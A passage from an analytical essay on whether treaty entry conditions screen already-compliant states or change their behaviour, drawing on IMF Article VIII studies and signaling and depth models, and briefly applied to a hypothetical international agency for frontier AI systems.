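# Do Strict Entry Conditions Change States or Only Admit Those Already Compliant? Treaty Evidence and an International AI Agency

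## What it means for a treaty to screen or to constrain

A treaty binds only the states that agree to it, so when its members keep the rules, an observer cannot tell straight away whether the treaty had anything to do with it. Membership, or the effort to obtain it, may have changed their behavior, an effect that scholars of international relations call constraining. Or the terms of entry may have sorted the candidates, so that the states that joined already behaved as the rules require or already meant to, an effect called screening. The difference matters to anyone designing a treaty or an international organization, because an institution that only screens can have an excellent compliance record while the problem it was meant to address stays about as bad as before.

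In a hypothetical world of a hundred states, a treaty bans a pesticide. Forty states banned it years ago, and they join. The other sixty, whose farmers still spray it, stay out. Every member meets the standard and no outsider does, but nobody sprays less than they would have without the treaty.

In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, von Stein (2005) says a treaty constrains if, other things being equal, a member would have complied less had it not signed, or a state outside would have complied more had it signed. She compares the researcher's position with that of doctors who test a drug by letting people choose whether to take it. The sick take it in the hope of a cure, and the healthy decline because of the side effects, so comparing the two groups' health afterwards doesn't show whether the drug works. Medical researchers avoid this problem by randomly assigning sick patients to the drug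 or a placebo, but nobody can randomly assign states to treaties. The bias also runs in the opposite direction for treaties. The sick choose the drug, which makes it look less effective than it is, whereas the states that join a treaty tend to be already compliant, which makes the treaty look more effective than it is.

### How much does a treaty demand?

The debate grew out of an optimistic view of international law. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) held that states have a general propensity to keep their treaties. They thought nobody could measure this, since there is no clear way to weigh Iraq's steady respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They took the propensity as a working assumption instead, for three reasons. Officials are short of time and find it easier to follow a rule than to reconsider each time whether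 following it is in the state's interest. Governments feel some obligation to obey the law. And because states need not sign treaties that do not suit them, the negotiated text already roughly matches what the parties are willing to do.

On this account, states that fall short of a treaty's requirements are seldom cheating deliberately. The text may be vague enough that states can honestly read it differently, or a state may lack money or trained staff. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, only about half the members had fully met its requirement to report their consumption, and most of the others were developing countries that could not do so without technical help. The required change may also take years, so a state that is still making it can look like a violator. If these are the usual causes, clearer drafting and assistance will do more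 good than sanctions, which are costly and hard to organize.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, called this outlook the managerial school. They accepted that compliance is generally good and that enforcement has had little to do with it, but disputed the lesson drawn from this. They describe a school board member who wants to know whether cutting the music budget did any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where rehearsals are down by 75 percent, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. The orchestras make about the same small number of mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. She has forgotten that orchestras choose what they play, and that hers may have switched to easier music, from Mahler to Haydn.

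Governments choose which treaties to join, and they seldom spend years negotiating one they expect to break. A compliance rate therefore means little unless we know how much the treaty demands. Downs and his co-authors call this the treaty's depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. A tariff ceiling set at the level every state already charges has zero depth, even if every state observes it. They answered the managerial school by arguing that compliance is high and enforcement rare mostly because most treaties are shallow.

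Depth is itself a counterfactual quantity, and Downs and colleagues admit that they use crude stand-ins for it, either the state of affairs at signature or the trend just before. SALT II, a Cold War agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, required significant cuts in launchers and bombers but still allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent, which was close to what the two sides had planned anyway. The later START agreement looks deeper because it cut strategic warheads by about 40 percent, but the baseline for that cut is the arms production of a Soviet Union that soon ceased to exist.

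Downs and his colleagues argue that states avoid deep agreements because depth makes cheating more tempting. In their worked example, two countries each start with a tariff of 100 percent and agree to equal reductions. As the agreed reduction grows, so does the benefit of the treaty, but the profit from cheating grows faster. Each country will therefore keep to a deeper deal only if it expects longer retaliation for breaking it. A reduction of 5 percent holds if cheating brings two periods of retaliation. If retaliation never ends, the deepest reduction the two can sustain is about 37 percent. The example is meant to show how depth relates to punishment, and its figures should not be applied to real trade talks because they depend on assumed preferences and an assumed interest rate.

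If deep treaties are rare, we can learn little from a good average compliance rate about how they would fare, so it justifies neither optimism nor pessimism about them. Downs and his colleagues say that deep agreements without much enforcement clearly exist, and that cooperation can deepen without punishment when technology, prices or ideas change so that states no longer gain from cheating. They write that their argument "fizzles" if strong temptations to cheat turn out to be less common than game theorists suppose. In their own best examples of growing depth, world trade rules and European integration, states accepted more demanding obligations and stronger enforcement together. Their warning is about what we can infer from compliance figures, and it seems to me that no amount of further compliance data could refute it.

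Chayes and Chayes had also offered a reason not to dismiss shallow treaties. Negotiators who want every state to join often begin with light obligations and raise them as experience grows. Members of the International Labour Organization, for example, first promised only to put its proposals before their own legislatures, and detailed conventions on working conditions came later. The text of a shallow treaty does not show whether stronger obligations will follow.

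Depth also varies from member to member, which an average hides. In the pesticide example, ten of the sixty spraying states might give up the chemical in order to join the treaty. The compliance cost, meaning what a state gives up by meeting the standard, would still be zero for the forty old members, but for the ten newcomers it would be a lost harvest or an angry farm lobby. The newcomers are marginal states, which meet the standard only because of membership or the wish for it. The compliance rate would be 100 percent both before and after they joined.

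### Before, at and after entry

With the ten newcomers, the pesticide treaty both screens and constrains. It keeps out the fifty states that will not accept its conditions, and it has changed the conduct of ten that will. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, argue that the two effects go together. Ratifying a treaty takes political effort, and breaking it later damages a government's reputation, so treaties screen out most governments that do not intend to comply or do not think they can. But a government may sign in good faith during a boom and meet a crisis three years later in which breaking the rule would be convenient. If it still complies where a similar government without the commitment would not, the treaty has constrained a state that it had also screened.

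A state can change its conduct before, at or after entry into a treaty. It may change before entry in order to qualify. It may change at entry, for example because its constitution makes a ratified treaty domestic law, which courts and ministries then apply. After entry, it may resist a temptation it would otherwise have yielded to, or it may change through socialization, a gradual shift in policy or preference that comes from taking part in an institution rather than from material reward.

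Screening and constraint are hard to tell apart mainly because states can change before they join. Suppose the ten newcomers banned the pesticide three years before they joined, in order to join. This is called anticipatory compliance. A researcher who compares their conduct just before and just after signature will find no difference, and will be inclined to conclude that the treaty admitted ten states that already complied, even though the treaty was the reason for the ban. Now suppose ten other states banned the pesticide for reasons unrelated to the treaty, and signed three years later because signing required no further change. Their year-by-year record would be identical to that of the first ten.

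Von Stein's dispute with Simmons and Hopkins over a currency rule of the International Monetary Fund was partly about how to interpret changes that states make before signing. Von Stein acknowledges that such changes could reflect either selection or the treaty's influence, and she prefers selection. She asks whether eventual members already differed from other states long before joining was a prospect, whether their conduct slipped once they joined, and whether the organization pressed for reform first and brought up membership only afterwards. These are sensible checks, but the second seems to me weaker than she suggests, because a state that reformed only to get in has good reason to relapse once it is a member. Simmons and Hopkins argue that early compliance can itself be an effect of the treaty, since a government that worries about its reputation after signing will want to be sure beforehand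 that it can comply. On their view, a study that measures change only from signature underestimates the treaty's effect.

Measurement of a treaty's effect may have to start even earlier, during negotiation. Chayes and Chayes describe negotiation at its best as a learning process in which governments revise their idea of what their interests are. A founding member may therefore sign with preferences that the drafting helped to form. No later comparison of members with outsiders would detect that effect.

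### How researchers try to separate the two effects

The usual starting point is a regression, a statistical procedure that estimates how one thing varies with another while holding further things constant. Chaudoin, Hays and Hicks (2016), in *Do We Really Know the WTO Cures Cancer?*, set out the structure that most studies share. In simplified form:

joins = f(XB + u)

complies = f(Xβ + α × joins + v)

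X stands for everything the researcher has measured about a state, such as its income or form of government, and B and β are the weights on those characteristics. The function f turns a score into a yes or a no. The letters u and v stand for whatever the researcher has not measured, and α is the effect of joining on compliance. Including X in the second line is called controlling for those characteristics. If rich states both join more and comply more, holding income constant keeps the effects of wealth out of the estimated effect of the treaty.

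The difficulty lies in u and v. A government with a strong will to reform is more likely to join a treaty and more likely to comply with it, but statistical yearbooks do not measure will. When an unmeasured cause like this affects both decisions, u and v are positively correlated, and the estimate of α includes the effect of political will. This is unobserved selection. In the study of treaties it usually makes the effect look larger than it is, because the states most inclined to comply are also the most inclined to join.

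Matching compares each state that joined a treaty with one that did not join but had similar measured characteristics beforehand, and drops states that have no counterpart. Researchers often combine the characteristics into a single number, the estimated probability that a state with that profile would join, and pair states with similar numbers. Matching depends less than ordinary regression on specifying the equations correctly. It does not directly account for political will, because two states can be alike on every measured characteristic and still differ in will. Simmons and Hopkins acknowledge this, but reply that a government's determination also affects related policies, which researchers can measure, and that someone who knows the countries can check the matched pairs for other differences.

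Matching can also miss anticipatory compliance. If researchers pair states by their conduct in the years just before entry, a state that improved its conduct in order to join is paired with one that behaved equally well for some other reason. The estimate then captures only the treaty's effect after entry.

A selection model tries to correct for the missing column by estimating the decision to join and the later conduct together, allowing u and v to be correlated. If states that joined against the odds, given their measured characteristics, also comply more than those characteristics predict, this suggests a shared hidden cause, and the model adjusts α. Von Stein used three equations, one for who signs, one for how signatories behave and one for how non-signatories behave. The researcher must assume a particular statistical distribution for the hidden causes, and should have at least one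 variable that affects whether a state joins but affects its conduct only through joining. Such variables are hard to find for treaties, because largely the same people in the same government decide both whether to join and whether to comply.

Chaudoin and his co-authors tested how badly these methods can mislead by running the equivalent of a placebo test. They took sixteen published studies of outcomes that a trade body hardly affects, such as torture or whether a country has a legislature, and added membership of the World Trade Organization or its predecessor to ninety-four of the original analyses. At the threshold they used, membership should have had a significant effect by chance in about 10 percent of cases, but it did in about 34 percent. Membership of a treaty on trade in endangered species gave similarly high rates. The common statistical corrections did not lower the rate and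 sometimes created new false findings. Chaudoin and his co-authors recommend asking how strong the hidden selection would have to be, relative to the selection that can be measured, to eliminate the estimated effect. This is a modest but realistic aim, and ordinary historical evidence is still needed to show what a government changed, when, and what it hoped to get in return.

### Why an AI agency raises the same question

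Suppose governments set up an international agency for the most capable AI systems and admit only states that require outside testing of such systems before release. A state with no company able to build one could join at once and comply perfectly without any company changing what it does. The condition would burden only the frontier states, those that host developers able to train the most capable models, and the agency would exist to affect their conduct. A long list of members with spotless records would therefore be very weak evidence that it had done so. Tougher terms might change what frontier states do, before or after entry, or might keep them out altogether. Downs and colleagues discuss admitting only states that will seldom need to break the rules, so that members can set and enforce a deeper standard, and they wonder whether governments must sometimes choose between tackling a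 problem aggressively and building a community of states. They answer, "We do not know." The choice would be harder for AI than for tariffs, because a single absent state could be the one where the most dangerous system is being developed.

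## Why a costly entry condition can reveal a state's intentions

Researchers struggle to separate screening from constraint because they cannot observe how much a government wants to comply. A treaty's founding governments have the same problem when they decide whom to admit. Every applicant will promise to keep the rules, even one that intends to break them. But the founders can ask applicants to do something burdensome first. An entry condition, meaning anything a state must do, prove or promise before admission, is informative if the states the founders want to keep out would find it too burdensome to meet.

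### Paying before and paying later

The theory comes from the study of crises, where one state threatens to fight and the other has to guess whether it is bluffing. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways a leader can make a threat or commitment believable. The leader can sink costs, for example by mobilizing troops, which costs money whatever happens next, or tie hands by committing publicly, so that voters and other domestic audiences will punish a retreat.

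A sunk cost does not change the later choice, because once the money is spent, fighting is no more attractive compared with giving in than it was before. It persuades only because a government that cared little about the dispute would not have spent the money. Tying hands does change the later choice by adding a penalty for backing down, but the government loses nothing if nobody challenges it. In Fearon's models, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal.

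A pure sunk cost can only screen states that want to join a treaty. A government that spends heavily on its application shows how much it wants to join, but the spending gives it no new reason to keep the rules afterwards. Tied hands can constrain a government, because they make the consequences of a breach worse for it when it is tempted to break the rules. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, applies Fearon's distinction between sunk costs and tied hands to institutions in this way, and treats signaling and commitment as two major mechanisms by which institutions might influence states.

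Ratification usually both requires political effort up front and constrains the government later. Simmons and Hopkins point out that a government must assemble a coalition that supports the policy and is willing to bind later governments to it. Opponents who foresee the later burdens will fight harder at the start, so the prospect of tied hands makes ratification more difficult. But a state's intentions can be harder to infer from an act that combines the two functions. Slantchev's *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (2005) models mobilization as something a state must pay for regardless of the outcome and that also improves its chance of winning. The combination makes bluffing possible, so an observer can no longer infer sincerity from the expense alone.

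Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, argues that Fearon's pair of sunk costs and tied hands is incomplete. A state pays sunk costs up front whatever it does later, and pays tied-hands costs later only if it breaks its word. Quek adds installment costs, which come later but fall due whatever the state does, like the upkeep of a foreign military base. Quek estimates the upkeep of a single base at about $260 million a year, and cites a figure of $384 million for the special infrastructure that holds American nuclear weapons at existing airbases abroad. Quek also adds reducible costs, which a state pays up front but can recover by doing what it said it would. A treaty body that requires yearly inspections imposes installment costs, and one that takes a deposit and returns it after ten years of good conduct imposes reducible costs. A state can stop paying installments, so they may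 need to be backed by a tied-hands device.

Quek then ran experiments on how credible people find each kind of signal. Sunk, tied-hands and installment costs made a signal more credible only when they were high, while reducible costs did so even when they were low. Foreign ministries can draw on intelligence and past dealings, so they may judge signals differently from the participants. Still, the results suggest that a token application fee would do little to convince anyone of a state's intentions.

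### The cost has to weigh more on the insincere

A high cost alone does not reveal a state's intentions. The economist Michael Spence, whose work Fearon adapted, described a seller who signals quality through an activity that costs more when the product is worse, so only sellers of good products can afford it. If the activity cost every seller the same, it would show how much a seller wanted the sale but not whether the product was good.

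Kydd's *Trust Building, Trust Breaking* (2001) builds a theory of admission on this idea. It starts from a conjecture by Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal that membership conditions grow more restrictive when states are uncertain about one another's preferences. Its case is NATO, the Western military alliance, which admitted Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic after the Cold War. Candidates had to meet standards on democracy, civilian control of the armed forces, and the settlement of border and ethnic disputes with their neighbors. Kydd argues that states committed to cooperation will be willing to meet such criteria and less committed states will not.

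An alliance can learn about applicants' intentions by requiring them to settle border disputes before joining. A government that has no designs on its neighbor's land gives up very little by signing a treaty that confirms the frontier, while one that hopes to recover a lost province gives up its claim to it. The alliance needs this difference to tell the two apart.

Suppose, hypothetically, that an alliance gains 2 from admitting a trustworthy state and loses 4 from admitting an untrustworthy one. It should admit an applicant only if the applicant is more than two-thirds likely to be trustworthy. If half of all applicants are trustworthy and the alliance cannot tell which, it should reject them all. Now suppose it requires a border settlement, which is a burden of 1 for a trustworthy state and 5 for an untrustworthy one. Membership is worth 3 to the trustworthy state and 4 to the untrustworthy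 one. Only the trustworthy state will settle, even though the untrustworthy state values membership more, so the alliance can safely admit any state that settles.

The entry condition fails to separate trustworthy from untrustworthy states if membership becomes too valuable. If membership were worth 6 to the untrustworthy state, that state would settle the border and join without becoming more trustworthy. The condition also fails if the alliance waives its criteria for a favored candidate, or accepts a declaration when it had asked for a treaty.

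In Kydd's account, NATO's membership criteria identified the more cooperative candidates and encouraged cooperation among states that hoped to join, which is anticipatory compliance. He adds that enlargement built trust among the new members but damaged it between NATO and Russia, since states left outside a growing security community may see it as a hostile alliance. Founders who choose strict criteria therefore have to consider how excluded states will react as well as how members will behave.

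### Ten states and one standard

Kydd's theory concerns what the founders learn. A second model shows how much behavior a standard changes. Let *B* be the benefit that a state gets only by being a member, *c* its compliance cost, and *E* the cost of proving that it complies, such as hosting inspectors and opening its records. A state joins and complies if

*B* ≥ *c* + *E*

Suppose *B* is 4 and *E* is 1 for every state, and ten states have compliance costs *c* of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 12. The first four already meet the standard. A state joins if *c* is at most *B* − *E*, which is 3 here, so seven join. Three of them, the marginal states, change what they do. In general, only states with *c* above zero and at most *B* − *E* change.

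All of this depends on someone checking that states comply. If the organization accepts a promise instead, a state can collect *B* and ignore the rule. All ten states then join, six of them break the rule, and no state changes its behavior.

A flat fee cannot replace the check. If the organization charges each applicant 1 and inspects nothing, a state that cheats still gains 3, and a state that complies gains 3 minus its compliance cost. All ten join, and six cheat as before. If the fee rises to 5, nobody joins, including the four states that already comply. No fee admits only the compliant states, because cheating is always at least as profitable as complying. If states valued membership differently, a fee would sort them by how much they wanted to join, and a state may want to join for reasons unrelated to the rule.

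The proof cost *E* has a similar defect, since it also burdens states that already comply. If it rises from 1 to 2, the state with a compliance cost of 3 drops out. If it rises above 4, even the four states that need to change nothing stay away. The proof cost is justified only because inspection makes cheating impossible, or at least risky.

The depth of the agreement, *d*, can vary. When *d* is 1, each marginal state changes its conduct by one unit. Multiplying both the required change and every state's compliance cost by *d*, while keeping *B* at 4 and *E* at 1, gives the following results.

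| Depth *d* | States that join | States that change | Change by each | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | none | 0 |

Compliance is 100 percent at all four treaty depths, but the total change ranges from 3 to zero. The most demanding version changes nothing, because only the four states that already met the standard will sign it. The weakest version has the most members but achieves less than the next deeper one. The total does not rise and fall smoothly, because each state drops out at its own threshold. At a depth of 3, the total is 3 again, all of it from one state.

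Raising the benefit *B* can also bring in marginal states, as lowering the depth does. At a depth of 2, raising *B* from 4 to 7 brings in two more states that change by 2 each, so the total change goes from 2 to 6. At a depth of 4, where no state changed when *B* was 4, raising *B* to 9 brings in two states that change by 4 each, for a total of 8. A deep standard with a large benefit therefore achieves more change than any standard could at the original benefit.

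This remedy has two limits. First, *B* includes only benefits that outsiders do not get. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, illustrates this with tariffs and pollution. A state can charge members one tariff and everybody else a higher one, but it emits a single quantity of ozone-depleting chemicals, and non-members benefit from any reduction. When the main benefit also reaches non-members, founders who want a larger *B* have to attach something else to membership. Second, a larger benefit also gives states more reason to cheat, as in the NATO example, so inspection has to be good enough to counter that.

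The founders can infer from a state's admission that its compliance cost was no more than *B* − *E* when it joined, but not whether the cost was 0 or 3. A state with a cost of 3 may stop complying if it receives most of the benefit on the day of entry.

### Starting small and admitting others later

If a demanding standard attracts only a few states, the founders could accept that for a time. In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) observed that scholars had written a good deal about why states want multilateral bodies but knew less about the supply side, meaning the standards for admission and the order and speed in which candidates enter. They claimed that large multilateral bodies that start small tend to become deeper than those that start with many members.

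Gilligan restates their reasoning with eleven states, ordered by how much pollution each would like the group to allow. State 1 wants the least and state 11 the most. Members choose a single limit by simple majority vote, so the median member gets its way. If all eleven join, the limit is the one state 6 prefers. If only states 1 to 5 join, it is the one state 3 prefers, which is considerably stricter. The founders can then admit other states as they become willing to accept a limit close to that one.

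The voting rule affects how long the strict limit lasts. Downs and his co-authors assume that decisions need a two-thirds majority. Suppose the five founders have set state 3's preferred limit, and they admit states 6, 7 and 8 without waiting for their preferences to change. Five of the eight members would now like a looser limit, but they need six votes. When state 9 joins, six of the nine want a looser limit, which is enough to change it. Under simple majority rule, the limit would already have loosened once states 6 and 7 had joined. A supermajority rule therefore lets the founders admit some less committed states, but only a limited number, without loosening the limit.

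Even if its assumptions hold, the argument does not show that a small group does more good than a large one. Excluding states 6 to 11 gets deeper cuts from the founders but, at least at first, none from the heaviest polluters. Gilligan also notes that, oddly, the treaty permits states 1 and 2 to pollute more than they would have anyway, because they would have stayed below state 3's limit.

### Does a wider membership have to mean a shallower agreement?

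Gilligan's main objection is that the trade-off between breadth and depth comes from assuming that every member must adopt the same policy. Many treaties don't require this. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, for example, set a different emissions level for each of the states it listed. In Gilligan's own model, a randomly chosen state proposes a treaty that names the states it invites and sets a separate limit for each. If all of them accept, the treaty takes effect, and members punish cheating by going back to their old policies for a while. If any state refuses, bargaining starts again with a new proposer. The proposer gives each state just enough to make it sign and comply.

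In his numerical example, four states would each emit 1 unit of pollution if left alone and a fifth, dirtier state would emit 2, for a total of 6. A treaty among all five lets the proposer emit 0.51, the next three 0.11 each, and the dirty state 1.34, which cuts the total to about 2.2. If the four cleaner states could commit to excluding the dirty one, the total would be about 3.5, because the dirty state would still emit 2 and the four members would emit 1.47 between them instead of 0.84. Admitting the dirty state makes the other members better off because that state cuts its emissions a little. They then have more than the minimum they need to sign, so the proposer can demand deeper cuts from them.

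The ten-state model gives a similar result if the organization can set each state's requirement separately. Suppose each state's compliance cost at a depth of 1 is its cost per unit of change. With *B* at 4 and *E* at 1, each state will accept a total cost of up to 3, so the state with a cost of 1 would accept three units of change, the state with a cost of 2 one and a half, and so on down to a quarter of a unit for the state with a cost of 12. All ten join, and the total change is about 6.7, while no uniform standard produces more than 3. But the organization has to know each state's cost, and every state has a motive to exaggerate it, so tailored terms bring back the problem of hidden intentions that a costly entry condition was meant to solve.

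Gilligan acknowledges another limit. In his example, the dirty state would be better off staying outside the treaty and benefiting from the others' cuts. It signs only because the model requires every invited state to agree before the treaty takes effect. Real treaties usually come into force once a certain number of states have ratified, so a state can hope that the others will go ahead without it. His result shows that admitting a reluctant state need not weaken the rules for everyone else, but not how to get that state to join.

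He also notes that the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the trade treaty that preceded the World Trade Organization, began in 1947 with 23 members, about 60 percent of the market economies at the time. Its founders invited states widely and soon admitted India, one of the most protectionist countries. He finds no sign that anyone debated a trade-off between broad membership and deep cooperation. He accepts that the trade-off can be real where members must share a single policy, such as the European Union's common currency.

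Statistical evidence on the founding of agreements mostly favors Gilligan. Bearce, Chernoff and Eldredge (2021), in *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, report that the few studies comparing agreements at their creation, including Bernauer and co-authors (2013) and Slapin and Gray (2014), found little support for a trade-off. Earlier work by Bearce, Eldredge and another co-author even found that agreements with more founding members had deeper written obligations. These comparisons share a weakness with compliance rates, because they cover only the treaties that governments concluded. Negotiators may have already removed strict clauses that they expected to drive states away.

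Bearce and his co-authors argue that the trade-off appears later, as an organization grows. They used a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from factors such as their size and the distance between them, to estimate how much extra trade was associated with joint membership. Both the GATT and the World Trade Organization had their largest effect on trade when they had the fewest members. The effect shrank as more countries joined and eventually became statistically insignificant, even though later entrants generally faced stricter terms of accession.

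Their explanation is that both bodies worked by consensus, so every new member could block a decision. Under the GATT, the losing side in a dispute could veto the ruling, and one study they cite found full compliance with only about two-fifths of the rulings that favored the complainant. Governments also replaced tariffs with other barriers that members could not agree to ban. The Uruguay Round, which created the World Trade Organization, did deepen the rules with a large membership, but it took more than eight years and heavy pressure from the United States and the European Community.

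The pattern fits the theory, but membership grew decade after decade, so anything else that gradually reduced the value of belonging would produce much the same pattern. The suggested mechanism also applies only to bodies in which every member has a veto. Founders who expect to admit less committed states later could keep the entry standard high and still end up with shallower agreements if each newcomer can block the next one.

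## The IMF's Article VIII: the dispute that framed the question

Von Stein's dispute with Simmons and Hopkins concerned a rule in the founding treaty of the International Monetary Fund (IMF, or the Fund), the organization that oversees exchange rates and lends to members short of foreign money. Article VIII commits a state to leave its current account free of restrictions. The current account covers everyday dealings with foreigners, such as paying for imports, freight, insurance and interest, or sending money to relatives abroad. Simmons explains in *International Law and State Behavior* (2000) that the national authorities should make foreign currency available when a bill for imports or foreign interest comes due. Governments may still control movements of capital.

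Governments are often tempted to break the rule. One that is running out of dollars may ration them, and one that wants to build up its industry may sell dollars to importers of machinery and refuse them to importers of cars. The IMF's *Articles VIII and XIV*, an Executive Board decision of June 1960, defines a restriction as a direct government limit on the availability or use of foreign currency. The IMF's *Payments Restrictions for Security Reasons* confirms that Article VIII covers all such limits, whatever the motive or circumstances. The Fund may approve a restriction that a member needs for its balance of payments, but only temporarily.

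A state can belong to the Fund without accepting Article VIII, because Article XIV lets a new member keep its existing restrictions and sets no deadline for removing them. Simmons estimates that a member had about a 25 percent chance of accepting Article VIII in its first five years and a 50 percent chance within 31 years. A state accepts by notifying the Fund, though the studies call these states signatories, and it can never withdraw its acceptance. It can still break the rule, and the Fund rarely punishes a breach, partly because members that vote for a penalty may worry about receiving one themselves.

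The Fund also offers no direct reward for accepting. In the ten-state model, the benefit *B* that only signatories receive is mostly credibility. Simmons argues that governments accept to convince traders and investors that they will keep the current account open. A legal promise discourages reversal because it refers to a published standard, brings regular reviews by Fund staff, and gives foreign firms and governments grounds to complain. Competition for business also seems to matter. When the share of states in a region that had accepted rose by one percentage point, the rate at which the remaining states accepted rose by about 2.7 percent.

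### An entry test that the treaty does not contain

Formally, the 1960 decision allows a state to accept Article VIII at any time, even while its restrictions are still in place. It is only "desirable" that the member first remove its restrictions as far as possible and satisfy itself that it is unlikely to need them again in the foreseeable future.

Fund officials turned this advice into something close to an entry condition. According to von Stein, they use the annual consultations to press a member to remove its restrictions, and usually urge acceptance only after it has removed them. The Executive Board has been fairly successful at keeping members from signing earlier. Simmons found in the Fund's archives that the Fund tended to advise delay when a country's balance of payments was under pressure. Members borrowing from the Fund also accepted at a rate more than 40 percent lower than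 otherwise similar members, so the Fund does not appear to have used its loans to press members to sign.

An applicant therefore has to behave as the rule requires already and expect to go on doing so, which is almost the definition of screening. The same condition could also constrain states, if some governments removed their controls because they wanted the status of a signatory. Or the Fund's yearly pressure may have persuaded governments to open their current accounts whether or not they cared about Article VIII, in which case the organization changed their behavior, not the legal commitment. Von Stein leans toward this last view. She thinks the Fund mainly helps to create the conditions in which states liberalize, and its entry requirements then pick out the states that have.

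The test did not keep out every unreliable state. The Dominican Republic, already a signatory when Simmons's compliance records begin in 1967, restricted payments every year through 1997. El Salvador restricted them from 1967 to 1993, and Italy from 1975 to 1982. By 1997, 38 members had a perfect record, although several of them had signed only a few years before.

### Four estimates from the same records

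The data record whether each of up to 133 IMF members restricted its current account in each year from 1967 to 1997. Signatories did so in 350 of 1,354 yearly observations, or about 26 percent, and non-signatories in 1,326 of 1,746, or about 76 percent. Crediting Article VIII with the full difference of 50 percentage points would ignore how states come to sign.

Nobody in the dispute believes that figure. The researchers all agree that states that sign differ from those that do not, but they disagree about how much of the gap is left after allowing for this. The most recent of the four estimates comes from *Flexible Causal Inference for Political Science* (Braumoeller, Marra and colleagues 2018), which uses the case to demonstrate a new statistical method. The estimates in the table are percentage-point reductions in the chance that a state restricts its current account.

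| Study | Method | States the estimate describes | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simmons | Regression | All states, with measured differences held constant | Up to 27 |
| von Stein | Selection model | The average non-signatory, had it signed | 13 at first, then close to zero |
| Simmons and Hopkins | Matching | The 42 to 47 signatories with close counterparts | 17.7 in the year of signing, 24.2 in the next |
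| Braumoeller and colleagues | Selection model with looser assumptions | Signatories and non-signatories separately | 5.9 and 10.5 |

Simmons controlled for economic conditions and for the number of years since a state had last restricted payments. The second control matters because a state that rationed dollars last year will probably do so again this year, and one that has gone ten years without rationing will probably not start. Her largest estimate, 27 points, applies to states in the second year after their last restriction. The effect then shrinks and disappears after about five years. Simmons attributes this pattern to reputation, because a government that has only recently opened its current account has the most to gain from showing that it will keep its word.

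### States that changed before they signed

Von Stein arranged the future signatories by the number of years left until they signed. About four years before signing, the share that restricted payments began to drop sharply, from 70 percent to 31 percent. It was lowest around the time of signing and rose slowly again from about two years later. Even long before they signed, these states were less likely to restrict payments than states that never signed.

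Von Stein then added a variable to the regression for states that would sign within four years. These states were 18 percent less likely to restrict than other non-signatories with similar economies, and she could not distinguish their conduct from that of states that had already signed. The Fund's informal test would produce this result. Measured economic conditions did not explain the change, so she suspected an unmeasured cause, such as new leaders who had adopted the Fund's economic views and would open the current account, then sign a few years later.

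Von Stein's selection model estimated the correlation between the unmeasured causes of signing and those of restricting. For signatories it was -0.53 on a scale from -1 to 1, so the unmeasured causes that led states to sign also made them less likely to restrict. For non-signatories the correlation was also negative but could have arisen by chance. Von Stein gives a sensible reason for the difference. The Fund can discourage unready states from signing but cannot force ready ones to sign, so there are fewer unreliable signatories than reliable non-signatories.

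To estimate the effect of the treaty, she took the average non-signatory and predicted how likely it was to restrict, first with the equation for non-signatories and then with the equation for signatories. The difference was 13 percentage points in the first year after a state opened its current account and almost nothing from the second year on. She concluded that selection bias accounted for 31 to 95 percent of the effect that ordinary regression had attributed to the treaty, depending on the year, and that Article VIII works mainly as a screen. On this view, the political effort of qualifying is large enough to deter governments that do not mean to comply.

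### How much of the drop was selection?

Simmons and Hopkins replied that von Stein had changed several things at once and attributed the whole difference to selection. They instead changed one thing at a time, looking mostly at states one year after their last restriction.

They began with the functional form, the curve that converts a state's score into a probability. Simmons had used the logit and von Stein the very similar probit, which her model requires. Switching from logit to probit reduced the estimate from 26 points to 22.

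The treatment of time mattered most. Simmons represented the years since the last restriction with a smooth curve, while von Stein used separate yes-or-no variables for the first two values and a straight line for the rest. Simmons and Hopkins added those two variables to the original regression, an ordinary one with no correction for hidden causes. The estimate was 12.4 points, almost the same as the 12.9 they got when they reran von Stein's own model.

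They also ran her model with the correlation between hidden causes fixed at zero, which switches off only the correction for selection. The estimates were 13.7 points for states that had restricted payments within the past year and 16.4 points for states a year further on. The correction lowered these to 9.8 and 12.9, a drop of about 4 points in each.

This is a persuasive answer to von Stein's claim about selection, but it does not restore the original 27-point estimate. She had a good technical reason to change how the model treats time. The standard software had placed the bends in Simmons's curve at zero, zero and seven years, so two of its terms were identical. Simmons and Hopkins accept that her approach is reasonable and call the original one "a reasonable choice but not the only possible one". If hers better describes how habits of restriction fade, the first estimate was too high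 for a reason that has little to do with which states sign.

The time controls cause a further problem that neither side discusses at length. A government that removes its restrictions in order to sign enters the regression with several years of compliance already on record. The control for past restrictions then accounts for its later compliance, and none of it is attributed to the treaty. Both regressions are therefore poor at detecting anticipatory compliance, which the Fund's entry test would be expected to produce.

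Simmons and Hopkins also thought that von Stein's estimator was faulty. She wanted the equation for signing to reflect only conditions up to the year of signature, so she added a variable that marks every later year. Only signatories have such years, so the variable predicts signatory status perfectly in them. A larger weight on a perfect predictor always fits the data better, so the software has no best value to find. They counted 1,232 observations that the model classed as signatories with a probability above 0.999999. They also objected that she gave no reason why the variables she used only to predict signing should have no other connection with restrictions.

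Even on the smallest estimates in their exchange, the treaty may matter a good deal. One year after its last restriction, a non-signatory has about a 24 percent chance of going back to restrictions, and a signatory has about an 11 percent chance. Von Stein can call this 13-point difference limited, while Simmons and Hopkins can point out that the risk has been cut by more than half.

### Matching and the marginal signatories

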